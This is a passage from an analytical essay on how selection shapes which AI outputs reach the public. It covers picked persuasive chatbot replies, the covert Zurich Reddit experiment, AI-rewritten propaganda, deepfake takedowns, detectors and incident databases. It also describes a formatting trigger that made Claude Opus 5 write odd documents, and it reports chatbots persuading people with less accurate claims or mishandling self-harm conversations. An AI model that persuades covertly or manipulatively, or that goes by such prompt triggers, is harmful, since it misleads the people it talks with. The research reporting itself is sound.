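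Six years later, a model's poems passed as human without anyone selecting the most convincing ones. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 readers each saw three poems by established poets and three from a model, drawn at random from 30 that it wrote from one plain prompt. Readers took 52% of the model's poems and 54% of the poets' for human work. With only 150 judgements of each sort, the model's figure could be anywhere from 44% to 60%, but nothing suggests that readers could tell the difference.

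The two experiments differ too much to compare their scores directly. For example, readers in 2026 judged one poem at a time, while those in 2020 knew that a human had written exactly one poem in each pair. The 2026 researchers had also put the model through a workshop that shaped its writing before the test. This moved the human effort from choosing among finished poems to improving the model, which raises the quality of every later poem.

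### Programs that pick the reply

A person can compare a few poems, but not a dozen replies at every turn of thousands of conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a program to compare the replies. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with language models that tried to change their minds about a political issue. The researchers measured participants' opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation.

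They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the participant's opinion. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the last experiment), and the participant saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive.

| Models that wrote the replies | Candidates per turn | Extra persuasion from picking |
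|---|---|---|
| Two open-weight Llama models | 12 | +2.32 points |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | 12 | −0.08 points (consistent with zero) |
| Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | 20 | +0.80 points |

For the smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, picking raised the average shift in opinion from about 6 points to about 9. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Testing only the small model's ordinary replies would have missed a third of the shift it could produce with picking. For the four models in the bottom row, which shifted opinion by about 10 points without picking, such a test would have missed less than a tenth.

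Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the large commercial models wrote more consistent replies, which left the picker less to choose between. That means a smaller σ in the formula for the average gain. The gain could also be smaller if the picker was worse at judging those models' replies, which would lower r. That seems less likely for GPT-4o, because the picker was trained on GPT-4o's conversations. The strongest models may also have already been near the limit of how far one conversation can move people.

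Even the gain for the Llama models was only about as large as that from a good instruction. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart. Instructions and training shift the whole distribution of outputs, so an evaluation of ordinary outputs can detect their effects if it uses the same instructions as the persuader.

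The researchers think their picker could have done better, because all the candidates at a given turn came from the same instruction. Candidates from several instructions would have varied more.

Picking also made the Llama models less accurate. The share of their claims that a fact-checking model rated accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points, although nobody had trained the picker to prefer falsehoods. The picker tended to choose replies with more claims. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, since telling the larger Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

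A team at the University of Zurich used automatically selected AI replies on people who didn't know they were taking part in a study. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how the team's accounts replied to posts in a Reddit forum where users invite counterarguments and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies. Another model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content before it was posted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months.

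Replies written from the post alone earned a delta 17% of the time, and replies that also drew on guesses about the user's age, gender and politics earned one 18% of the time. Ordinary comments by human users earned one about 3% of the time. These figures compare the best of 16 AI drafts with the average human comment. The experiment had no group that received an unpicked AI reply, so it can't show how much of the difference came from picking. Picking can't explain all of it, because replies from a model that the team had trained on the forum's past successes were picked from 16 drafts in the same way and earned a delta only 9% of the time.

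The experiment also had an unplanned selection effect. The team replied to 1,061 posts but excluded those that users later deleted, leaving 478. If people who found a reply unconvincing or irritating were more likely to delete their post, the remaining posts would overstate the success rate.

By 2026 researchers were having to select skilled human persuaders to give AI real competition. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers picked the most persuasive members of a pool of ordinary participants, gave them time to prepare and offered them prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was told to supply information, the instruction that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and it was still more persuasive.

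### Human curation as a bottleneck

Kamali and colleagues conclude that human curation is a bottleneck to producing fake images at scale. Whether curation is a bottleneck depends on how many images someone needs. At ten seconds an image, looking through 3,000 takes a little over eight hours and yields 450 convincing fakes, a pace that would seriously limit an operation that wants a million different images. But someone who wants a single fake photograph of a politician can choose from ten candidates in a couple of minutes, and one image can be enough to mislead a lot of people.

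Two developments since 2024 weaken the claim even for large operations. First, generators have become more consistent, at least with text. The small gains for commercial models and the random poems of 2026 both suggest that an operation can skip the picking and lose little when nearly every output is good enough. Outputs still vary in quality, though. In the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, picking from 20 candidates made the commercial models 0.80 points more persuasive.

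A small gain from picking could mean either that a model is reliably good or that it is reliably flawed. Kamali and colleagues noticed that Midjourney's images often shared a glossy look that was hard to get rid of, and curation helped Midjourney least. The look might explain the small gain, since picking can't remove a flaw that every output has. With only 39 prompts divided among three generators, though, this explanation is a guess.

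The other development is automated picking, in which a program compares 16 replies in seconds at little cost. The gain then depends on r, how well the program's scores predict human reactions. Hackenburg and colleagues needed more than 56,000 conversations to train their picker. Few propagandists could run an experiment that large, though a company with a popular chatbot or an advertising business already has comparable data. A cheap alternative is to ask an ordinary language model which candidate is best, as the Zurich team did. It is uncertain how well such a judge predicts real persuasion, and if it predicts poorly, adding candidates doesn't help much, because the judge increasingly picks outputs it has overrated.

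DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence campaign, hardly curated its output. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other sites almost word for word. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed the 22,889 articles the site posted between April and November 2023 and found that daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as in its busiest earlier period.

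Nobody can have checked the articles carefully, because some were published with the model's notes attached. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed. The selection weight for the site's AI outputs must therefore have been close to 1, as it was for Grok's public replies. Other leaked notes contained importance scores for the source articles, so the operators were apparently using AI to select which stories to rewrite, rather than which outputs to publish.

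Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets persuaded readers. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the website equally credible in both cases. Ten articles per period is a small sample from a site that published thousands, so the switch could have reduced quality without the survey detecting it, though any loss was evidently small.

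The operators could be careless with most of the articles because those weren't meant to persuade anyone. Wack and colleagues think they served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. The operators put their care into a dozen or so elaborate false stories about Ukraine, which were the ones that spread, and used the model to fill the rest of the site. One of the Ukraine stories claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of Congress.

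## What platforms remove and what audiences spread

Publishing an output doesn't guarantee it an audience. Platforms remove some posts, while ranking systems and resharing multiply the views of a few others.

Let v(x) be the average number of views that output x receives once it is public. The share of x among everything people view is then

w(x)v(x)p(x) / Σ w(x)v(x)p(x)

A platform lowers w(x) when it blocks an upload. Deleting a post later lowers v(x) instead, because the post loses only its future views.

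### Counting posts, views or people

Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 AI images that together depict 100 real people. Twenty are deceptive fakes of two politicians, 40 are sexual fakes of 38 private individuals, and the rest are harmless. The political fakes average 1,000 views each, the sexual fakes 10, and the harmless images 100.

| Kind of image | Share of images | Share of views | Share of people depicted |
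|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 94% | 82% | 60% |
| Political fake | 2% | 17% | 2% |
| Sexual fake | 4% | 0.3% | 38% |

Harmful images make up 6% of the images, but they receive 18% of the views and include 40% of the people shown. If the platform removed every political fake, the harmful share of views would fall to 0.4%, but 38 of the 40 people in the harmful images would be no better off. Views are a reasonable guide to how many voters a fake could mislead, but they poorly reflect what a sexual fake does to the person in it.

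### How fast platforms take images down

In 2024, whether X removed an AI-generated nude image depended on which form the victim filled in. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, generated nude images of five women who don't exist, checked that they resembled nobody real, and posted them 50 times from ten new accounts. They reported half of the posts under X's policy against non-consensual nudity and the other half as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that obliges platforms to act promptly on valid notices.

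X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours (20.3 hours on average) and temporarily suspended the accounts that posted them. In the other group, it removed no images in three weeks and took no action against the accounts.

Each group contained fewer than 25 independent decisions, perhaps only about five, because X handled the copyright reports in batches and removed all the copies of one woman's image within minutes of each other. Even with five decisions per group, removing all five in one and none in the other would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.008 on Fisher's exact test). But the true removal rate for nudity reports could then have been as high as 45%.

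The nudity form required official identification, while the copyright form required a street address and a link to the original picture. If X silently rejected nudity reports when it couldn't verify the sender, a real victim with valid identification might have had more success than the fictional women.

Few victims can use the faster route, a copyright complaint, because copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph. X also passes the complainant's name and contact details to the person who posted the image. In a pilot test, reporting one copy of an image left identical copies online, even on the same account.

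The law has since changed, and according to Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, with penalties of $53,088 per violation. Platforms must also remove identical copies, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. In the week before the deadline, Indicator reviewed the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms. This review tested whether victims can file a report, but not whether platforms act on it. Repeating Li and colleagues' audit would test whether they do.

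Li told Hindi that the Act might fix the failure on the platforms' side, but that victims still have to search for the images, report them and start again when they reappear elsewhere. Fast mandatory removal could also take down lawful material. A rule about identical copies misses variations, which a generator can produce in seconds. Platforms recognise known images by a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and Li and colleagues point out that people can get an edited version past such a filter.

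Even a quick takedown may come after a post has received most of its views. Suppose half of a post's eventual views arrive in the first 12 hours, half of the remainder in the next 12, and so on. Removing the post 20 hours after publication would prevent about 31% of its views, and removing it after 48 hours only 6%. The legal deadline is counted from the report rather than from publication, so the real delay is longer. Late removal still helps with an intimate image, which an employer or a relative might otherwise find years later.

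### AI images in samples from X

Researchers can only collect public AI images that are still online. In *TWIGMA*, Chen and Zou (2023) searched Twitter (now X) for 19 hashtags such as #aiart and #midjourney and gathered 805,650 images posted between January 2021 and March 2023. About 10% of the images they looked for were already unavailable because users had deleted them or Twitter had removed them.

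Chen and Zou compared their collection, TWIGMA, with DiffusionDB, a set of images made with Stable Diffusion on a chat server in August 2022. DiffusionDB is closer to a record of what people generate, while TWIGMA is closer to a record of what they show to others. The two overlapped substantially, but TWIGMA had a distinct cluster of images that DiffusionDB lacked, which were often sexual and in styles such as anime. People may have been more likely to publish sexual images than other kinds. But the collections cover different models, users and dates, any of which could explain the cluster.

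Audiences also favored images unlike human art, giving the least similar about 32 likes on average and the most similar about 24. Among accounts with similar numbers of followers, the gap was 19%. Many of the highly liked images that differed from human art were sexual pictures in an anime style, so Chen and Zou caution against treating likes as a measure of artistic value.

A person who wants an image to pass as a photograph doesn't tag it #aiart, so TWIGMA misses most attempts at deception. An automatic detector can check untagged images, but it also makes errors. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, prompted GPT-4o for a one-word verdict on whether each of 2.46 million images was AI-generated. The images came from July to September 2024 posts about the US presidential election. Of those it could process,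 GPT-4o labelled 12.3% as AI-generated. A separate detector labelled the text of 1.4% of posts as AI-generated.

GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.96 on a test set of 1,200 AI images and 1,200 others. Different mixes of missed AI images and false alarms could produce that score. The mix matters a lot on X, where most images aren't AI-generated, so even a low rate of false alarms would wrongly flag many images.

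| Errors consistent with the test score | True share of AI images on X if 12.3% are flagged |
|---|---|
| Catches 92% of AI images, never flags others | 13.4% |
| Catches 96% of AI images, flags 4% of others | 9.1% |
| Catches every AI image, flags 8% of others | 4.7% |

In the middle row, three in ten flagged images would be false alarms. The calculation also assumes that GPT-4o did as well on election posts as on the test set, whose genuine pictures came from a general collection of web images. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), which tests detectors on political deepfakes from social media, warns that such images often mix real and synthetic elements, or show crowds or cartoons, features that standard test sets don't reflect.

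GPT-4o gave no usable answer for 9.5% of the images. Content moderation made some impossible to download, and the model refused to judge others, probably because they were sensitive. Harmful images are therefore likely to be overrepresented among the missing ones.

Chen and colleagues also report that 10% of image sharers accounted for 80% of the AI images. The 10% must refer to all 379,000 users who shared any image, which makes it about 43% of the 88,000 accounts with images that GPT-4o flagged as AI-generated. Sharing was therefore less concentrated than the 10% figure suggests. GPT-4o flagged about 275,000 images. If a tenth of the flagged accounts had shared 80% of them, the other 79,000 accounts would have had only 55,000 flagged images between them, although each shared at least one. Many of the flagged accounts outside the 10% may have shared no AI images, because with a false-alarm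 rate of 4%, GPT-4o would have wrongly flagged about 81,000 images, almost one per flagged account.

The study also identified 128 accounts that posted many AI images and had many of them reposted. Of these, 83% paid for X Premium, which gives subscribers priority in replies and searches. X's ranking may have helped those images spread, although people who post a lot may simply be more willing to pay.

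### How far AI fakes travel

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, used Community Notes rather than an image detector to identify AI fakes on X. These notes are corrections that users write and X displays once raters with differing views find them helpful. The researchers collected 82,076 posts that had received such notes between January 2023 and January 2025, and had a language model check whether each note mentioned AI. The model classed 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) as AI-generated.

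| Measure | AI posts compared with other misleading posts | After adjusting for the post and its author |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | +40% | +12% |
| Reposts | +17% | +16% |
| Likes | +48% | +19% |

The first column implies that AI posts, 7.3% of the total, received about 10% of the impressions. The adjustment accounts for features such as topic, media type and follower count. AI posts were more likely to contain pictures or video and to be about entertainment, though their authors had fewer followers on average.

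The posts in the sample had more than 168 billion impressions in total, or about 2 million each on average. Users tend to correct posts that many people are seeing, so the sample consists mostly of misinformation that had already spread widely. If users correct a silly AI picture only once it has spread very widely, the AI posts in the sample will look more viral than other misinformation even if AI fakes in general are not.

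In this sample, posts that a language model rated as more believable received fewer impressions. The model rated 77% of the AI posts as having low believability, compared with 61.5% of the others. But Drolsbach and colleagues had told the model that every post was misleading, which probably lowered its ratings and may have obscured differences between posts.

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) compares the reach of deepfakes with that of all posts instead of other misinformation. Deepfakes received 0.5% of all views on X, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%. If those views were spread evenly, a person who saw 200 posts a day on X would see a politically harmful deepfake about once every five days. Almost half of the deepfakes were benign or non-political, and the non-political ones tended to get more views than the political ones.

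Deepfake posts in the Canadian data typically received fewer views than other posts, whatever the author's political leaning. This is compatible with the findings of Drolsbach and colleagues, because an AI fake could easily spread less than the average post about an election but more than the average piece of viral misinformation.

### The argument that demand is the limit

Low figures like the Canadian ones roughly match what Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) expected in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argue that generative AI will have modest effects on misinformation at most, because how far misinformation spreads depends on how many people want it rather than how much of it exists.

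Misinformation was already free and plentiful before generative AI, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. Most of the consumption came from a small group who sought it out, often because they distrusted institutions or were strong partisans. If those people can already find as much as they want, additional fakes compete for the same limited attention, so p(x) rises in the formula for views but v(x) falls.

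Simon and colleagues make a similar argument about the quality of misinformation. Photoshop has long allowed people to make convincing fakes, and most of the public would rarely see improved ones. AI can also improve reliable news, which is far more common. They estimate that for misinformation to gain on reliable content overall, its appeal would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much. They also argue that AI doesn't reduce the cost of reaching people, and that political messages seldom change many minds even when campaigns tailor them to the recipient. *Generative AI and elections*, by Simon and Altay, applies the same reasoning to voting.

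Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined every case in WIRED magazine's worldwide database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters had used AI for campaigning, the apparent aim was to improve their materials. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar to each deceptive case without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the US election, in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or staging, were seven times as common as AI content.

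Both counts include only fakes that somebody exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may be missing many entries, and the fakes most likely to be missing are those that fooled everyone. A successful AI fake would also be missing from the News Literacy Project's count, so the true ratio could be lower than seven to one. However, journalists were looking hard for AI fakes in 2024, and one entry in WIRED's database turned out to be a video with a hired actor.

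Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) agree that deceptive deepfakes were rarer than expected but disagree about why. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections for a working paper, *Generative Propaganda*, which has the same title as Wack and colleagues' study of DC Weekly. Indian influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious to lower the risk of legal trouble or reputational damage, but that kind of caution doesn't restrain foreign operators who can't be sued.

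The interviews also suggest that AI helps propagandists with distribution as well as production. Propagandists can use it to reword one message many times, so that the copies look like the work of different people and are harder for platforms to detect. More of the copies then survive moderation, so the message spreads further. The interviews have limits, though. The people interviewed in Taiwan track and counter propaganda, and they could describe only what they had noticed. Creators in India had reason to present their own work in a good light.

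Simon and colleagues also wrote before the experiments in which chatbots shifted political opinions by about 10 points in a single conversation. But the participants were already talking to the chatbot, so the experiments didn't test how hard it is to reach people.

Campaigns with money can get around that problem by paying to promote their ads. By early October 2026, Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, had found average spending of about $470,000 per ad. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 election cycle, which implies at most about $62,000 in 2024. More than 70% of AI campaign videos had no label disclosing the use of AI, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured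 $137 million on AI-made ads*.

These figures weaken any forecast that AI material will reach few people because it has to compete for attention. An advertiser can choose one output and pay for millions of views. In that case v(x) depends on the advertiser's budget, and a count of free posts on X would miss most of the audience. The figures don't refute the demand argument, though, because an AI-generated ad need not be deceptive, spending doesn't measure persuasion, and campaigns would probably have spent much of the money on other ads anyway.

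### When a small audience is enough

Neither essay extends the argument to sexual deepfakes. Simon and colleagues mention that non-consensual pornography harms women even if it doesn't grow in scale, and Kapoor and Narayanan list it among the real dangers of AI before turning to politics. They were right not to extend the argument, because most of its premises are false for sexual deepfakes.

The first premise, that supply already meets demand, holds for political stories but not for sexual images of specific people. A partisan who wants to read about corrupt opponents can choose from thousands of interchangeable stories, but someone who wants a sexual image of a particular classmate has no substitute, and the image doesn't exist until somebody makes it. The many unanswered requests on 4chan suggest that there is plenty of unmet demand for such images.

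A political campaign can easily spend a few hundred dollars on a skilled editor. That price would deter most teenagers, but nudification sites charged about 31 cents an image. Kapoor and Narayanan's observation that people could have made the same fakes without AI is therefore much less reassuring for private individuals than for politicians.

A sexual fake can do harm without convincing anyone. When a user publicly asks Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, anyone who sees the request can tell that the resulting picture is fake, but it still humiliates her. A "made with AI" label might protect voters from a false story, but it would do little to help her.

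Finally, a political fake needs a larger audience to do harm than images like those in Li and colleagues' audit. The audit's 50 posts averaged about eight views over three weeks. A political fake with so few views has failed, but if the audit's images had shown a real woman, the eight viewers could have included her colleagues or her brother. Some images do harm with no audience because their makers use them for blackmail. Their selection weight is zero, so they would be missing from every sample of published outputs.

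The argument partly applies to celebrities. Someone looking for sexual fakes of a film star can already find many, so one more may add few views to the total, although it violates her privacy again. For a private individual, each additional viewer raises the chance that someone who knows the victim will see the image, so limiting distribution helps even though the harm begins before the image spreads.

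Fontana and colleagues found that 85.9% of the confirmed conversations in which people abused Grok in February and March 2026 targeted a single person. Content creators made up 25.1% of the targets, celebrities 23.9% and private individuals 22.7%. Hawkins and colleagues report that deepfake models also imitate a range of people, from celebrities to Instagram users with small followings.

Fontana and colleagues' percentages appear to count a person again each time a new conversation targets them. A celebrity targeted by ten users would then count ten times, while a private individual is more likely to appear once. If each person were counted once, private individuals would probably make up more than 22.7% of the victims. Their share of the views is probably smaller, because they have fewer followers and strangers don't search for their names. A platform that dealt with the most viewed images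 first would tend to reach images of private individuals last.

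## What published outputs reveal about a model

A tester samples a model's outputs and tries to predict what will reach the public. Someone who sees only published outputs has to infer the reverse, what the model usually produces. The selection weight w(x) relates what the model produces to what gets published, so anyone who knew it could undo the selection.

### Counting each output more than once

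The standard method for undoing selection is inverse-probability weighting. If people publish one in a hundred outputs of some kind, each published one represents a hundred generated ones and should count 100 times. In general, each published output x(i) counts 1/w(x(i)) times. With h(x) equal to 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one,

estimated harmful share = Σ h(x(i))/w(x(i)) ÷ Σ 1/w(x(i))

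where both sums run over the published outputs.

In the earlier example, people published 30 of 100 harmful outputs and 99 of 9,900 harmless ones, so 23% of what the public saw was harmful. Weighting by dividing each count by its publication rate recovers 30/0.3 = 100 harmful outputs and 99/0.01 = 9,900 harmless ones, which gives the true rate of 1%.

Viewers who don't know how much more likely people are to publish a harmful output than a harmless one have to guess, and their estimate of how often the model produces harmful outputs depends almost entirely on that guess.

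| Assumed publication rate of harmful outputs, relative to harmless ones | Estimated harmful share of generated outputs |
|---|---|
| 100 times as high | 0.3% |
| 30 times (correct) | 1% |
| 10 times | 2.9% |
| The same | 23% |
| One tenth | 75% |

The same 129 published outputs fit every row equally well, so collecting more of them wouldn't help.

The method cannot account for kinds of output that nobody publishes. Suppose 200 of the 9,900 outputs counted as harmless were harmful answers in private conversations that nobody posts. The true harmful share would be 3%, but the estimate would stay at about 1% even with correct weights for everything published, because there would be no published examples of these answers to weight.

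Very low publication rates cause a milder problem: they make estimates unreliable even when the rates are known. If people publish one in 1,000 outputs of a harmful kind and a model has produced 500 such outputs, there is a 61% chance that none has been published. If exactly one has, correcting for the publication rate gives an estimate of 1,000, twice the true number.

Some conclusions about a model don't require knowing how likely different outputs are to be published. A single genuine output proves that the model can produce that kind of output. The likelihood of publication also hardly matters for Grok's replies on X, which become public automatically.

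### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect reports of harm involving AI, mainly from the news. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database and human editors check them, while the OECD monitor uses language models to sort news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. It counted 9,218 in the OECD monitor, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm.

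Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter an incident database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise AI as the cause, a record has to survive, the record has to reach somebody who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. Because the chances multiply, an incident with an 80% chance of passing each filter has a 26% chance of being included, while one with a 50% chance at each has less than a 2% chance.

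*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that surprising or controversial incidents are more likely to enter AI incident databases because the news prefers them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) predicts that harms that build up slowly will rarely appear, because databases define an incident as a single event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gives a child's growing dependence on a chatbot as an example of a harm the databases probably miss.

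Mengesha and colleagues estimated how large the gap can be. They looked for conversations in which an American sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

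If these figures are accurate, the database had one entry for every 1.2 million harmful responses in 2024 and one for every 330,000 in 2025. Entries rose sixfold while the estimated number of harmful responses rose by two thirds. The harmful share of the conversations fell from 60% to 33%, so chatbots were probably handling these conversations better, although someone who saw only the database would conclude that the chatbots were getting worse.

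The estimates in the millions are very rough. They rest on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and on its figures for how often its models responded badly. OpenAI measured those rates on conversations it described as challenging, so applying them to all conversations with such signs probably overstates the harm. The two rows also differ in severity, because the estimate counts a weak reply as harmful, while the entries include deaths. Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 describe individual cases, and the rest are safety tests and general reports.

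Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals because a stable reporting bias cancels out in a comparison of two periods. But their own figures suggest that the bias wasn't stable here. One reason to expect this is that, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention to AI increases reporting, which may later decline as AI becomes routine.

Entries also don't correspond one-to-one with outputs or events. The monitor's page *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* is one entry for about 3 million images. Its AI-written summary calls all of them non-consensual, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose totals match the summary's, said its count could not establish that. Other events produce several entries because the monitor may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate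 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matches for their self-harm question in the monitor's 2025 data, but only three individual cases after removing duplicates and general reports.

### The Claude Opus 5 "glitch text"

In July 2026, users of Anthropic's new model Claude Opus 5 noticed that a message ending as if more text should follow, such as "see the below" followed by a dash, could make the model write a strange document instead of a reply. Many of the examples they posted were disturbing, including imaginary conversations with users who had delusions.

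In the forum thread *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, one commenter inferred from the posted outputs that the model was drawing on safety-related training. The original poster suspected selection instead, because people are more likely to post safety-related texts than cooking recipes, and said the linked outputs were the most shocking ones rather than a representative sample. Even so, the poster thought the glitch produced more safety-related text than usual. Another commenter reported getting almost only safety-related text, but most of their prompts said "see the transcript below", which may have led the model to make up chats.

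The disagreement was therefore partly about w(x) and partly about p(x), since users who typed different prompts were sampling from different distributions. Users' accounts also differed. *What Claude Saw Below* reports that delusions involving AI were the most common theme in the several hundred of these texts its author generated. He thinks the likeliest explanation is that Claude had access to saved memories of his work on that subject. Even if he had published every output, they would have shown what the model wrote for him, not for most people.

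*I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes a systematic test of messages consisting of three dashes or similar formatting marks. The blogger sent 1,369 requests through two programming interfaces and saved every response. The responses included essays, short stories and technical specifications, and 14 of 160 early ones mentioned cartography in their first line. Three dashes produced a document in at least 7 of 12 attempts without a system prompt, but in none of 24 when a line in the system prompt explained that Claude was chatting with a user.

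The blogger kept everything, so these percentages have a known denominator, which the forum examples lack. They don't settle the forum's dispute, because the trigger was different and the post gives no overall share of disturbing texts. Someone could have settled it by running the forum's prompts a few hundred times from an account without saved memories and counting the results. That may no longer be possible, since *What Claude Saw Below* could not reliably trigger the glitch in Opus 5 after 1 August.

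### Fake-image detectors

Researchers also use published fakes to test detectors, which are programs that estimate whether an image, video or recording is AI-generated. Detectors usually do much worse on fakes that have circulated than on fakes made in a laboratory.

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio for *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, all of which people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item, so guessing gets 0.5. Three open-source image detectors averaged 0.97 on the test sets from their original publications but 0.54 on the new images. Video and audio detectors did about as badly. The best commercial image detector was right 82% of the time.

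These results don't describe the average fake online. Many of the items came from a checking service that people often used when they couldn't tell whether something was real, so hard cases are probably over-represented. But the researchers left out items they couldn't classify, which may have been the hardest.

In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from news events and fact-checks to gather 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, most of which had circulated as apparent photographs, and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised visual detectors averaged 58% balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracy on fakes and on real photographs), compared with about 80% on eight earlier test sets. General-purpose AI models averaged 73% on the new set.

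Some of those earlier test sets came from other parts of the internet. Chameleon consists of realistic images from online art communities, and the AI images in ITW-SM come from social media accounts that openly share them.

| Detector | Chameleon | ITW-SM | WildAIGC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAID | 93.7% | 95.7% | 62.5% |
| PE-518 | 90.9% | 91.3% | 60.6% |
| DDA | 82.4% | 87.2% | 64.6% |
| B-Free | 76.6% | 89.7% | 66.6% |

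Curation may be one reason for the low scores in the last column, since people publish the fakes that look most real. But circulating fakes also differ from laboratory images in other ways, which some studies isolate.

Platforms compress and resize uploads, which can erase the faint traces that detectors rely on. To measure this, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025), in *TrueFake*, designed a dataset by sending the same 60,000 images through Facebook, X and Telegram, so that any change in a detector's score must come from the platform. *So-Fake* (2025) found clear drops in accuracy for many detectors after images were re-encoded or reposted, and *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) found that the same detector can give very different scores to copies of one image. Laboratory datasets can instead add misleading traces. In one widely used set, the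 real images are JPEG files and the fakes are PNG files. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that one detector seemed to improve under heavy compression partly because of this mismatch, and about half of the improvement vanished once all the images had the same format.

Small edits are hard to detect regardless of compression. Yu and colleagues traced 20 edited images to the original photographs. In 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the 24 detectors and models they tested accepted both versions as real. In one case, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to make it appear that a fire hazard had been cleared, and none of the 24 correctly told the edited version from the original.

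Newer generators explain part of the gap for video. Two of the detectors Chandra and colleagues tested were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator. After further training on data that included such videos, the difference shrank to 5.4%. Tuning a detector's training better can also improve accuracy. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) used this approach to raise one simple image detector's accuracy on the 2024 images from 63% to 81%.

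The closest evidence on curation comes from Chameleon, whose images deceive people. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that these images pushed the accuracy of leading detectors towards chance. But OmniAID and PE-518 are right more than 90% of the time on Chameleon, and a detector in *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) reached 86%. Images that fool people therefore don't necessarily fool detectors, and curation for realism probably isn't the main reason OmniAID and PE-518 do so much worse on WildAIGC-Bench.

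A direct test would compare a curated image with uncurated ones from the same prompt and generator. Kamali and colleagues showed people 39 curated images and 482 uncurated ones, which would suit this test. Running detectors on both sets would measure the effect of curation alone.

Platforms' removal of fakes can also make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 fakes and the platform deletes those 900. A researcher who then tests the detector on the remaining 100 will find that it catches none.

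### Training on what people kept

Developers train new models partly on data from the web, which now includes the outputs that users of earlier models chose to publish. Suppose a new model trains only on an old model's published outputs and copies their distribution perfectly. If people keep selecting in the same way, then after t rounds the share of output x is proportional to

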